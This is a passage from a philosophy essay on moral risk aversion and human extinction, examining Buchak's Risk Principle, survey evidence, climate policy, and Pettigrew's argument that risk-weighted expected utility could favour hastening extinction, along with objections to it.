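Even if many attitudes to risk are rational, it doesn't follow that we may use any of them when we choose for others, let alone that we must use a cautious one. Buchak fills this gap with her Risk Principle. Under this principle, if we know a person's attitude to risk, we should use it when we choose for her. If we don't, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude a reasonable person could have. She suggests, very speculatively, that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to this limit, and with it Launch scores only 76.8.

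The limit also bounds the amount of caution. With a power of 2.5, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes gets 2.5 per cent of the weight, and the worst 5 per cent gets 12 per cent. The launch becomes acceptable once the chance of extinction falls to about 6.3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a risk-neutral agent. Refusing the launch at a risk of one in a thousand therefore requires a much steeper risk function or a different reason, such as the value of the later future.

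To support the Risk Principle, Buchak imagines a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts in her car aren't working. In her view, the driver would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak concludes that people can fault us for taking too much risk on their behalf, but not for taking too little. She admits that she doesn't know why this asymmetry exists, and that decision theory gives no obvious reason for it.

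Her admission matters because there are more even-handed alternatives. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) suggest we could use the average of all reasonable attitudes to risk, or call one option better only when every reasonable attitude ranks it higher. The second alternative gives no ranking in the launch case, since a risk-neutral person prefers Launch and a moderately risk-averse person prefers Hold. An argument by the philosopher Hecht also suggests that caution shouldn't always be the default. If someone's life is below a minimally decent standard, a gamble may be her only chance of reaching it, and Hecht thinks we may sometimes take the gamble for her.

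In the abstract of a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. The connection yields a schema for principles about risk-taking that covers both known and unknown attitudes, and she thinks we can fill it in several ways. If the connection holds, the asymmetry could have the same source as the view that we should give priority to the worst off. We should then give more weight to a person's bad possible futures than to her good ones, much as that view gives more weight to badly off people than to well-off people.

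But this would raise a new difficulty. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) discusses an earlier argument by Buchak that treats choosing for someone under risk as a problem of justice between her possible future selves. Under the Risk Principle, we should follow the person's actual attitude to risk when we know it. Thoma points out that if the worst-off possible self has a special claim, it is unclear why that claim should lapse when we learn that the person enjoys taking risks.

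### What people say about choosing for strangers

Buchak claims that the Risk Principle fits our considered practices, and Yeo's experiment is one of the few sources of evidence for or against this. Yeo asked participants in the United States what was morally required, because people can prefer an option without thinking it is right.

Ninety-eight people gave usable answers about the captain's choice. Some chose between saving 45 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving all 50, and others between saving five for certain and a 10 per cent chance of saving all 50. The test statistic Yeo reports implies that 22 of the 98 (22 per cent) thought the sure rescue was required. The other 76 split 40 to 36 between thinking the gamble was required and thinking either option was permissible. In the toxic gas case, either 23 or 27 per cent of 103 people thought the sure option was required.

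These numbers count against Buchak less than they first appear to. The captain draws lots to decide which 45 people to save, so each islander has a 90 per cent chance of survival under either plan. An islander who thinks only of her own survival has no reason to prefer the sure rescue, however risk-averse she is. Only someone risk-averse about the total number of survivors has to prefer it.

Yeo's follow-up study tests Buchak's Risk Principle more directly. A passer-by finds a stranger unconscious and poisoned, and can give her either an antidote that guarantees nine more years of life or one with a 90 per cent chance of ten more years. Other participants chose between one certain year and a 10 per cent chance of ten. Nobody can ask the stranger how she feels about risk, so if each year is equally valuable, the Risk Principle requires the sure antidote. Yeo received 97 usable answers, and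 his statistics imply that they split 37, 31 and 29 between the three options, so at most 38 per cent agreed with the Risk Principle. In a similar case about harm to one person, the most popular answer was that either option was permissible.

The experiment casts some doubt on the claim that a cautious default is part of common sense, but it is weaker evidence about whether the default is correct. About half of the participants failed the attention check in the follow-up too. Yeo also acknowledges that his results cannot distinguish between risk neutrality and a moral theory that, like Buchak's theory of rationality, permits several attitudes to risk.

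Yeo also tested one reason for distrusting people's judgments. With money, people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely but seek it when a gain is unlikely. In one study they were willing to pay an average of $63 for a 90 per cent chance of $100, but $10 for a 5 per cent chance. A similar inconsistency in moral judgments would make them look unreliable. Yeo found no significant difference between answers about 90 per cent and 10 per cent chances. But each group had only about 50 people, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference, and he notes that the results might not carry over to much smaller probabilities, such as 0.001 per cent. Many of the extinction risks that worry people are closer to that size.

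Research on how people choose for others gives the Risk Principle no more support. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People are more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and less cautious in other settings.

### Climate policy

Buchak applies the Risk Principle to climate change by adding that we don't know how future people will feel about risk. They haven't authorised us to decide for them, and we have no good reason to think our attitudes are representative of theirs. She concludes that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give much more weight to the worse outcomes.

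In her numerical example, an "industrious" policy allows unlimited emissions and carries a 5 per cent chance of six degrees of warming. A "precautionary" policy reduces that chance to 1 per cent. Severe warming is worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people. If it doesn't happen, everyone gets 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one. Buchak takes the 5 per cent from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report and offers the other numbers as an illustration. Together they give the following scores:

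| Policy | Present people, risk-neutral | Future people, risk-neutral | Future people, r(p) = p to the power 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 425 | −25 | −764 |
| Precautionary | −10 | −100 | −248 |

If everyone is risk-neutral, both groups prefer the industrious policy. Future people prefer precaution if they are even a little risk-averse, with a power above about 1.18. Buchak argues that we can't give their preferences less weight than our own, because they are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, though she doesn't claim that their preference automatically settles the matter. If the groups are equally large and we add up the scores, precaution wins by a fairly small margin, because future people gain 516 from it and present people lose 435. If future people squared probabilities instead, they would gain only 325, and there would have to be about a third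 more of them than present people for precaution to win.

Buchak offers this approach as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires serious measures against any serious environmental harm that we cannot rule out. Critics say that this principle lacks a justification, is vague about what counts as serious, and ignores the downsides of precaution. REU has a general theory behind it, needs no threshold at which a harm becomes serious enough to act on, and takes those downsides into account. On the figures above, future people with the power 2.5 would accept a loss of up to about 1,029 units in the no-warming outcome to reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 1. Risk-neutral people would accept up to about 424, and maximin would set no such limit.

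These are advantages over a rule that simply forbids certain risks. But the argument needs probabilities, and Buchak leaves open what a group should do when they are imprecise or disputed. The argument also assumes that the future people in the table will exist under either policy. That is false when the catastrophe is extinction, though it may seem harmless for the people Buchak has in mind, who will live within the next 200 years or so.

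### The roped climbers and the reasons for deference

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adapts Buchak's principle to choices that affect many people. He says that when a decision might harm members of a group, we should combine their attitudes to risk into one, giving more weight to the more risk-averse members. We then apply the combined attitude to the total value of each outcome. His example is the leader of a group of climbers who are roped together in bad weather. If they continue, they may get a wonderful view from above the clouds or suffer serious harm. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that a few of them are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should lead the group down.

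Most people will probably agree about the climbers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation: the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that it explains the intuition better. Suppose a patient has agreed to a risky operation that will benefit her on average, but her doctor doesn't know how she feels about risk in general. It seems fine to operate, but it might not be if the doctor had to allow for the possibility that she is very risk-averse. Similarly, you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking whether she likes gambling, presumably because the worst that can happen is that she wins nothing. Pettigrew can avoid the wrong verdict about the raffle by limiting his principle to harms, but then harm, rather than risk attitudes, seems to explain the verdicts.

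Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why we should defer to other people's risk attitudes. On Buchak's view, an attitude to risk is a way of pursuing one's goals, not one of the goals. If so, using a different attitude when choosing for someone need not make anything worse for her, and we may have little reason to adopt hers unless we act as her legal proxy or elected representative. Thoma makes a similar point about a shopper who always picks the left of two heads of lettuce she can't tell apart. If you shop for her and pick the one on the right, you haven't failed to respect her, because the habit has no moral importance. Risk attitudes may matter more than that, perhaps as part of someone's character, but even a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act on her behalf.

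The alternative is to say that risk attitudes help to determine what is good for a person. Stefánsson and Bradley, for instance, allow people to care about chances for their own sake. If you refuse a gamble for that reason, then someone who takes it for you deprives you of something you valued, even if you win. On this view there is a much better case for deference, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the view leads to a conflict when a decision affects more than one person. They describe two policies for distributing benefits to Ann and Bob, with the probabilities at the top of the table:

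| | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: Ann | small | small | small |
| Policy A: Bob | large | nothing | nothing |
| Policy B: Ann | large | nothing | small |
| Policy B: Bob | small | small | nothing |

If a small benefit is worth 1 and a large one 10, and Ann and Bob both square probabilities, they both prefer policy A. Under policy A, Ann gets a small benefit for certain instead of a gamble that might leave her with nothing. Bob will probably get nothing under either policy, and he prefers a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. But in every column the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. It seems that an impartial person should regard the policies as equally good, and it would be hard to justify imposing even a small burden on someone else to get policy A. We have to give up either this kind of impartiality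 or the idea that policy A is better because it is in everyone's interest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best solution is to deny that people's risk preferences reflect what is good for them, which removes one of the main reasons for deferring to those preferences.

### Respecting individuals or maximising the total

Mogensen's objection begins with the same conflict. In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen (2022) gives an example in which two people each have a welfare of 5. We can leave things as they are or toss a coin that will give 11 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person squares probabilities, and so values the coin toss at 2.75 and would rather keep 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. If we add up each person's REU, we leave things as they are. If we add up welfare within each outcome and then apply the shared risk attitude, as Pettigrew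 recommends, we toss the coin.

Buchak supports the Risk Principle by arguing that we should take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject. Mogensen argues that this idea favours leaving things as they are, since that is what both people want. Pettigrew's version of the principle overrides that preference, so respect for their attitudes can't justify it.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, answers that we primarily need to justify the risk attitude we use, rather than the choice that results from it. Utilitarianism requires us to value total welfare but doesn't specify how to pursue it when we are uncertain. Two rational people with the same evidence might also assign different probabilities to an event, and a utilitarian acting for both would need a fair way to choose between those probabilities. She could choose a risk attitude in the same way, by combining the attitudes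 of the people affected. If they complain that they all preferred the other option, she can reply that each was thinking about their own welfare while she was thinking about the total.

Pettigrew's reply shows that his principle is consistent with a utilitarian view of what is valuable, but it does less to explain why anyone should find the principle respectful. Mogensen responds that if no risk attitude is best for promoting the good, a consequentialist has no reason to favour the attitudes of the people affected, so the reason must come from an independent ideal of respect. Under that ideal, it would surely also be wrong to overrule what both people want for themselves. I might be glad that you consulted my attitude to risk, but much less glad if you applied it to options I wasn't choosing between.

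### People who might never exist

Adding up each person's own REU is therefore the more natural way to respect people's attitudes, but it works only for people who exist in every possible outcome. If the launch goes wrong, later generations will never live. Mogensen, like many philosophers, thinks that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome in which she doesn't exist. For someone in those generations, the REU of Launch is then undefined, because the formula needs her welfare in every outcome. Pettigrew can still apply his rule, because the total welfare in each outcome is defined, but that rule seemed to lose its connection with respect for people's attitudes.

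Mogensen considers several ways around the problem. We could assign zero welfare to people who don't exist, and then apply the Risk Principle to future generations much as before. He finds this incredible, and compares it to saying that logic has a temperature. We could also consider only the people who are certain to exist. He thinks this is perfectly reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future. In the launch case, it would give us a reason to be cautious on behalf of the people alive now, who would die if the launch went wrong, but not on behalf of their descendants.

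A more ambitious proposal is to work out each person's REU on the assumption that a population including her exists, add up the results for each possible population, and then apply the risk function again to the populations. Mogensen shows that this method can count adding a happy person as a loss. In his example, Afryea exists in all three equally likely states, and two other people exist in some of them. Adding a third person to one state, with a life worth living and no effect on anyone else, lowers the option's score from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because the new person makes the populations in two of the states identical, so the rule now treats those states as a single event. It discounts the risks within the event and then discounts the event itself.

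Mogensen concludes that no known principle both respects people's risk attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. He doesn't prove that such a principle is impossible, but it is up to those who want to base caution about extinction on the attitudes of future people to find one, because extinction is the clearest case in which the size of the population depends on what happens.

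Even if we could be sure that future people would exist, our choices would affect who they are. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that it extends to attitudes to risk. They imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The child would grow up wanting stability and be risk-averse. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to be satisfied but will grow up to love risk. The first child's risk aversion would favour waiting and the second child's love of risk would favour not waiting, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

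A natural solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it. The cautious child's attitude would then apply only to having a child early, and the bold child's only to having one later. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with another example. A couple will have a child who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy wherever they live. In a quiet suburb the child would be slightly better off either way but would grow up cautious, and in the city the child would grow up bold. A bold person values an even gamble more highly than a cautious person does, so on this view the couple should move to the city. They would then be choosing slightly worse outcomes with the same probabilities, only because their child would mind the risk less.

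Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem and says that we should be risk-averse at least if every population we might create would be risk-averse overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will hold, and point out that the same puzzles arise if possible populations are risk-averse to different degrees. The objection has less force against Buchak's default, which applies when we don't know people's attitudes and doesn't depend on what they turn out to be. But for the same reason, her default relies more heavily on the asymmetry that she couldn't explain.

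Someone can still be morally risk-averse on her own account despite these objections. She can say that bad outcomes for the world deserve extra weight whatever anyone else thinks about risk, so she need not identify the people affected or combine their attitudes. But she can then no longer say that she is only avoiding risks that others might reject. If many attitudes are reasonable, as Buchak says, then someone who gives extinction no more weight than its probability is reasonable too, and it is unclear why that person would be wrong to launch. This is close to Steele's conclusion that risk aversion gives us no convincing moral reason to prefer one option to another. The risk-averse person also cannot assume that her attitude favours human survival. A long future might contain terrible suffering, and Pettigrew has argued that enough risk aversion would make extinction the safer choice.

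## What moral risk aversion recommends about human extinction

Moral risk aversion recommends guarding against whichever outcome is worst. In the launch case that is extinction, but if people survived for a very long time in misery, that could be even worse.

A small change to the launch case is enough to reverse a risk-averse agent's choice. If she squares probabilities, she scores Launch at 81 and Hold at 85. Now suppose that holding back, but not launching, carries a slight chance of a future worth −100, as bad as the best future is good. Once that chance is above about 1.1 per cent, Hold scores less than 81 and she launches, accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a much smaller chance of misery. If launching carried the chance of misery instead, the same risk aversion would favour caution about extinction even more strongly.

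### Pettigrew's challenge

Pettigrew (2022) built an argument about charitable giving on this possibility in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, and published a revised version in *The Monist* in 2024. He addresses longtermists, who think our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. Longtermists usually argue from expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of what is good, replaces expected value with REU, and finds that the argument now supports hastening extinction. He offers this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. In the working paper, he hopes the argument goes wrong somewhere but isn't satisfied that he has found where.

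He considers four futures. In the happy future, ten billion people at a time live lives of extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. The middling future is a catch-all in which humanity might last the full billion years with mixed or mediocre lives, or have happier lives for a much shorter time. In the third future, humanity goes extinct within a century. In the miserable future, it survives for a billion years, but almost everyone suffers without relief, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy.

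One unit of value is a year of life at the level of the happy future, which is therefore worth 10^19. Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the miserable future is worth −10^19. He changed several of the other numbers between the two versions:

| Future | Value, working paper | Probability, working paper | Value, *Monist* version | Probability, *Monist* version |
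|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^13 | the remainder | 10^11 | the remainder |
| Extinction | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The argument depends on the assumption that the Happy Future Fund also makes a long, miserable future slightly more likely, because it might make the future long without making it happy. Pettigrew compares this to virologists who make a virus more dangerous so they can develop treatments and vaccines, at the risk that the virus escapes.

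In the working paper, a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by six in ten billion. It raises the probability of the happy future by three in ten billion, the middling future by two and the miserable future by one. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by six in ten billion and lowers the probability of each of the other futures by two in ten billion. In the later version, Pettigrew supposes that either charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 (he writes "one in ten thousand", but his formula uses the smaller figure). The other three probabilities change in proportion to their starting values, so the Happy Future Fund adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. He adopts this ratio because many longtermists expect the rise in average well-being over the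 past thousand years to continue.

In both versions of Pettigrew's paper, a risk-neutral donor gives to the Happy Future Fund. Her donation adds about two billion units of expected value in the working paper and one billion in the later version. But Pettigrew finds that if she weights probabilities by r(p) = p^n, with n above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. He regards this as moderate risk aversion. When n is 1.5, a donor values a 50% chance of 100 units at about 35 units.

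### Why a little risk aversion matters so much

The reversal comes from the way REU treats very small probabilities. If a donation slightly raises the probability p of the best outcome, that outcome's weight rises by about n × p^(n−1) times that increase. When p is one in a million and n is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.0015, so the donor counts hardly any of the improvement. The weight of the worst outcome depends on the probability of getting something better, which is close to 1. The risk function is steepest there, with a slope of about n, so the donor counts a small rise in the chance of misery at about one and a half times its real size.

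At these values, then, each bit of probability added to the miserable future counts a thousand times as much as the same amount added to the happy future. In the working paper the Happy Future Fund adds only three times as much to the happy future. It does worse than nothing whenever 3 × p^(n−1) is less than 1, which is true for any n above about 1.08. Pettigrew doesn't state this threshold, but it follows from his numbers, and the approximation behind it agrees with his appendix. For n = 1.5, the totals Pettigrew gives put the Happy Future Fund 1.4955 billion units below doing nothing, and the approximation gives the same figure. (The appendix misplaces some digits in the total for the Quiet End Foundation, which should be about 9,983,000,700,000, but the ranking is correct.)

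Someone with n at 1.08 is almost risk-neutral, since she values a 50% chance of 100 units at about 47 rather than 50. Even less risk aversion is enough to rank the Quiet End Foundation above doing nothing. The foundation lowers the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures by the same amount, and the values of those futures cancel out, so a risk-neutral donor thinks it worse than doing nothing by only about 2,000 units. Almost any risk aversion outweighs that difference. This result is a peculiarity of the working paper's numbers, which the later version corrects by making the changes in probability proportional. In that version, the Happy Future Fund ranks below doing nothing, and the Quiet End Foundation above it, only when n is above about 1.41.

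The same weights can be described as a view about suffering. On the later numbers, a donor with n = 1.5 weighs changes in the chances of bliss and misery much as a risk-neutral donor would if she thought the miserable future was about 316 times as bad as the happy future is good. A risk-neutral donor would oppose the Happy Future Fund if she thought misery was more than about 100 times as bad, or three times on the working paper's numbers. Pettigrew notes that some people do think we can suffer more intensely than we can enjoy ourselves. Moral risk aversion is therefore not the only way to reach his conclusion, but it doesn't require assuming that suffering is worse than happiness is good.

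### If the miserable future were impossible

We can separate the effect of misery from the effect of risk aversion by removing the miserable future and calculating again. Suppose that the Happy Future Fund still adds as much probability as before to the happy and middling futures, and takes all of it from extinction. With n at 1.5, a donation then has the following effects:

| Effect of a donation to the Happy Future Fund | Working paper | *Monist* version |
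|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with the miserable future | +2.0 billion | +1.0 billion |
| Risk-averse, with the miserable future | −1.5 billion | −8.9 million |
| Risk-neutral, without the miserable future | +3.0 billion | +1.0 billion |
| Risk-averse, without the miserable future | +4.5 million | +6.3 million |

Without the miserable future, the risk-averse donor also considers preventing extinction good, but she values it less than the risk-neutral donor does, by a factor of about 670 in the working paper and about 160 in the later version. Even so, 6.3 million years of very happy life is far more than the roughly 7,000 years added in Pettigrew's comparison case, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness. The risk-averse donor should therefore still prefer the Happy Future Fund by a wide margin.

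This is consistent with the launch case, where extinction is also the worst outcome and risk aversion makes us more cautious about it, because the two cases differ in what we would be saving. On the later numbers, a risk-neutral donor values a donation at about one million units for making the middling future more likely, and about a billion for making the happy future more likely. Risk aversion raises the first figure to 1.5 million, since humanity will very probably get at least a middling future if it survives. It cuts the second to under five million, since the happy future remains very unlikely. Hold secures a good future for certain, so its benefit resembles the first kind. Risk aversion should make a person more cautious about extinction if she expects a decent future, but it weakens her case for caution if that case rests on a remote chance of an astronomically good one.

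### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak had already made a similar distinction in her 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture (transcript, Global Priorities Institute 2019). She calls a programme "existential insurance" if it lowers the small probability of something terrible, such as extinction, nuclear war or catastrophic warming, and an "existential lottery ticket" if it raises the small probability of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies or becoming immortal. She compares both with a health programme that is certain to do a modest amount of good.

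In her example, the terrible outcome is worth −200, and the health programme adds 2 to every outcome. Insurance that shifts one percentage point of probability from the terrible outcome to a neutral one also adds 2 in expectation. To complete the example, suppose the neutral outcome is worth 0, the wonderful one is worth 200, and the terrible and wonderful outcomes each have a 5 per cent probability. A lottery ticket that shifts one percentage point from the neutral outcome to the wonderful one also adds 2, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent among the three. A risk-averse donor who squares probabilities values the insurance at 3.82, the health programme at 2, and the lottery ticket at 0.22.

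Buchak concludes that a morally risk-averse donor should prefer insurance to health, and health to lottery tickets, if all three have the same expected value. In the working paper, Pettigrew summarises the lecture as requiring us to try to avert extinction rather than improve people's health, and to improve people's health rather than the chance of a wonderful future. Buchak was more cautious, saying that the value of insurance is a consideration in its favour, but that a health programme could still deserve the money if it did enough good. In the example, the programme would have to do nearly twice as much expected good as the insurance. She also assumed that no outcome is infinitely good or bad, since an infinite value would swamp any difference in the weights.

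Buchak and Pettigrew use the same decision theory but reach opposite verdicts about preventing extinction, because Pettigrew's example includes an outcome worse than extinction, a miserable future, while Buchak's includes nothing worse than the catastrophe being insured against. Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely and a happy future more likely, but it also makes a miserable future a little more likely. For a risk-averse donor who accepts his numbers, the best insurance would be a programme that made misery less likely.

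### Preventing misery without ending humanity

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue against Pettigrew that even if we should be very risk-averse, we could try to prevent the things that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. If two programmes reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that replaces misery with a middling or happy future is better than the one that replaces it with extinction, whatever our attitude to risk. Direct work on these threats would also benefit people alive now and appeal to far more people.

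The comparison changes if the direct work is much less effective. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recognise that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to eliminate permanently, since they could return at any point in a very long future, whereas extinction would end them forever. But they argue that trying to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. Few people would give up having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail, because everyone would have to comply and nobody could conceive by accident. Other routes to extinction, such as a war between great powers, would cause terrible suffering and could leave survivors in a worse world. If so, nothing like the Quiet End Foundation could exist, because nobody could make extinction more likely without also making misery more likely.

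This seems a strong reply to the practical conclusion, but it is less effective against the underlying ranking. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept this when they say that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were our only options. A risk-averse person who takes Pettigrew's numbers seriously would still have to be glad, on balance, to learn that a painless natural event had slightly raised the chance of extinction and proportionally lowered the chance of every other future. Many people will find that hard to believe, even if nobody can act on it.

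They also describe a case in which risk aversion gives strange advice about when to go extinct. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 70 per cent chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 per cent chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. An agent who squares probabilities values one planet's future at −2, so she would prefer it to be extinct. Our civilisation could end now, or it could wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting us prevent civilisation on the other planet too.

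REU favours ending now, which scores −2, over waiting, which scores −15.5, even though she thinks neither planet's future is worth the risk. Waiting creates a 50 per cent chance that both planets end up extinct, which is a middle outcome. This halves the chance of the best outcome, a utopia on the other planet, from 70 per cent to 35, and REU cuts that outcome's weight by more than half. The weight on the worst outcome falls too, but not by enough to compensate. Someone who simply wanted to prevent great suffering would have a reason to wait, so aversion to moral risk is a different concern from aversion to suffering, even though both can count against a long future.

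### Other things that might matter

Pettigrew measures value only by human pleasure and pain, and a different account of value could change the result. He points out that including animals and artificial minds probably wouldn't help the Happy Future Fund, because more beings would suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one. Humanity might also keep treating other beings as badly as it now treats animals in factory farms.

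Art, science and philosophy are more promising. If they are valuable in themselves, and not only because people enjoy them, they make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With n at 1.5, the happy future would have to be worth nearly three times as much for the Happy Future Fund to beat doing nothing on the later numbers, and over 300 times as much on the working paper's numbers. If the donor squares probabilities, the later numbers require a factor of about 900. Valuing great art and knowledge as much as all the happiness in the world would only double the value of the happy future, which isn't enough in any of these cases.

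One could also hold that the existence of intelligent or moral beings is good however they live, which would make even the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew doubts this, because he thinks we value such beings for what they can do, such as loving one another and creating art, and in the miserable future they never do these things. He gives a similar answer to appeals to our wish that humanity continue, or to our debt to past generations who made sacrifices for us. He thinks that we want humanity to continue in a good way, and that past generations wanted this too. His answer seems right about a future that is certain to be miserable. But it is less clear that past generations would have wanted us to give up a very probable decent future to avoid a one in ten million chance of a terrible one.

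Others will object that ending humanity would be wrong however the calculation turns out. Pettigrew replies that most moral theories allow very large stakes to override other considerations. For example, people who believe in a right to have children often think it can be overridden if exercising it would cause immense misery to many people. This reply works against longtermists who use the same reasoning to set aside competing duties, but not against someone who holds that no stakes could justify ending humanity.

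### Doubts about the probabilities

Pettigrew calls his probabilities very speculative, and some matter much more than others. Raising the chance of extinction in the later version from 1 per cent to one in six does not change the ranking at n = 1.5. The chance of the happy future matters more, because REU heavily discounts a probability as low as one in 100,000. If the happy future instead had a probability of one in ten and the miserable future one in a thousand, still a ratio of a hundred to one, the Happy Future Fund would be worse than doing nothing only if n were above about 3. Buchak's speculative limit for reasonable risk aversion was close to 2.5, so on these numbers even the most cautious reasonable person should want to prevent extinction.

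A lower chance of misery has the same effect. If the happy future keeps its probability of one in 100,000 but the chance of the miserable future falls from one in ten million to one in a billion, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at any plausible level of risk aversion. The donation makes the middling future more likely by one in 100,000, and that benefit alone outweighs the tiny increase in the chance of misery.

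It would be hard to show that the probability of a billion years of misery is one in ten million rather than one in a billion. So Pettigrew has shown that risk-averse people can't take their opposition to extinction for granted, but not that they should welcome it. Their verdict depends on the probability of that miserable future, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. A risk-neutral person with the same values needs only to believe that preventing extinction raises the probability of a happy future by more than it raises the probability of a miserable one.

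### Can a risk-averse person choose consistently?

Another way to resist the argument is to reject REU. Pettigrew considers an objection to it involving Sheila, a birdwatcher who cares only about how many new species she sees. On Monday she must choose between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 and one where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. On Tuesday she has a similar choice, except that the risky reserve offers 100 species if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. The two possibilities are equally likely, and all the species are different. If Sheila is risk-averse and takes each choice separately, she picks the safe reserve both times and sees 98 species. Picking both risky reserves would have guaranteed her 100.

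Pettigrew replies that Sheila avoids this if she knows on Monday what she will face on Tuesday. If she chose the risky reserve on Monday, she would choose the other risky reserve on Tuesday, because that would guarantee 100 species. If she chose the safe one, she would choose safely again and end up with 98. She therefore picks the risky reserve on Monday. If she doesn't know what is coming, she may end up with 98, but Pettigrew thinks this is no more embarrassing than what can happen to someone who maximises expected utility. Such a person may accept one bet, receive new evidence, and then accept another that guarantees a loss when combined with the first.

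His reply works for a single person who looks ahead and cares about the total, but it may not work for a donor who cares mainly about what her own gift achieves.

### Making things go well and making a difference

Donors often want to be sure that their money does some good. A donation to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly achieve nothing, because humanity will either survive without it or go extinct despite it. A donor may therefore prefer to save a hundred children. This looks like moral risk aversion, but the risk she wants to avoid is that her donation makes no difference, not that the world goes badly.

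The later version of Pettigrew's model, which leaves out the miserable future, shows how far the two attitudes can diverge. With n set to 1.6 in both cases, a donor who is risk-averse about how well things go values a donation to the Happy Future Fund as highly as about 3.2 million certain years of very happy life. A donor who is risk-averse about her own impact values it at only about 2,000 years, assuming her donation matters only in the 1 in 100,000 case where it turns extinction into survival. She would rather save the hundred children, who gain 7,000 years in total.

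The philosopher Hilary Greaves and several co-authors have argued that this second attitude conflicts with benevolence. A benevolent person wants things to go well, and it shouldn't matter much to her whether she is the cause. For example, suppose a relief convoy will feed 100 people if the eastern road is open and nobody if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. A donor can pay for an airdrop that feeds 10 more people in either case. Or she can send the convoy by the western road instead, which is open exactly when the eastern road is closed, and add spare supplies that will feed 11 more people in either case.

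With the airdrop, there is an equal chance that 10 or 110 people will eat, and with the western road, 11 or 111. Anyone who cares only about how many people eat should prefer the western road, however risk-averse she is. But a donor who is risk-averse about her own impact may prefer the airdrop, because it is certain to feed ten people who would otherwise go hungry. If she switches to the western road and the eastern road turns out to be open, 89 fewer people eat than if she had done nothing. By choosing the airdrop, she gives up a better prospect for the people she wants to help in order to avoid the risk of making things worse herself.

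Buchak makes a related point in the lecture published by the Global Priorities Institute. She considers two charities that each do either one or three units of good per dollar, with the outcomes not perfectly correlated. A risk-averse donor with two dollars does better to give one to each. If the outcomes are independent and equally likely, and the donor squares probabilities, splitting the money scores 3.25 and giving it all to one charity scores 3. But Buchak adds that the spread of all donors' money matters, rather than the spread of any one donor's. If everyone else is already giving to one charity, a donor may insure against its failure by giving everything to the other.

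Many donors who each want to be sure of making a difference can together do much worse than they could have. If two donors faced Sheila's two choices, with lives in place of birds, each would save 49 people for certain, even if she learned that the other had taken the risky option. Together they would save 98 people when they could have been certain of saving 100. The loss can be far larger with extinction. On Pettigrew's later numbers, a thousand donations of the kind he describes would remove the whole 1 per cent risk, if their effects simply added up. A thousand donors who were risk-averse about their own impact, with n at 1.6, would instead save 100,000 children and leave the risk unchanged.

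## Irreversible loss and the value of waiting

The reasons for caution considered so far assume that society decides only once whether to launch, but often it can wait and learn more before deciding. A society that holds back by mistake can still launch later, whereas nobody will be left to correct a mistaken launch. Many people would give this asymmetry as their main reason for caution about extinction, and it has no obvious connection with a dislike of gambles.

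### What "irreversible" means

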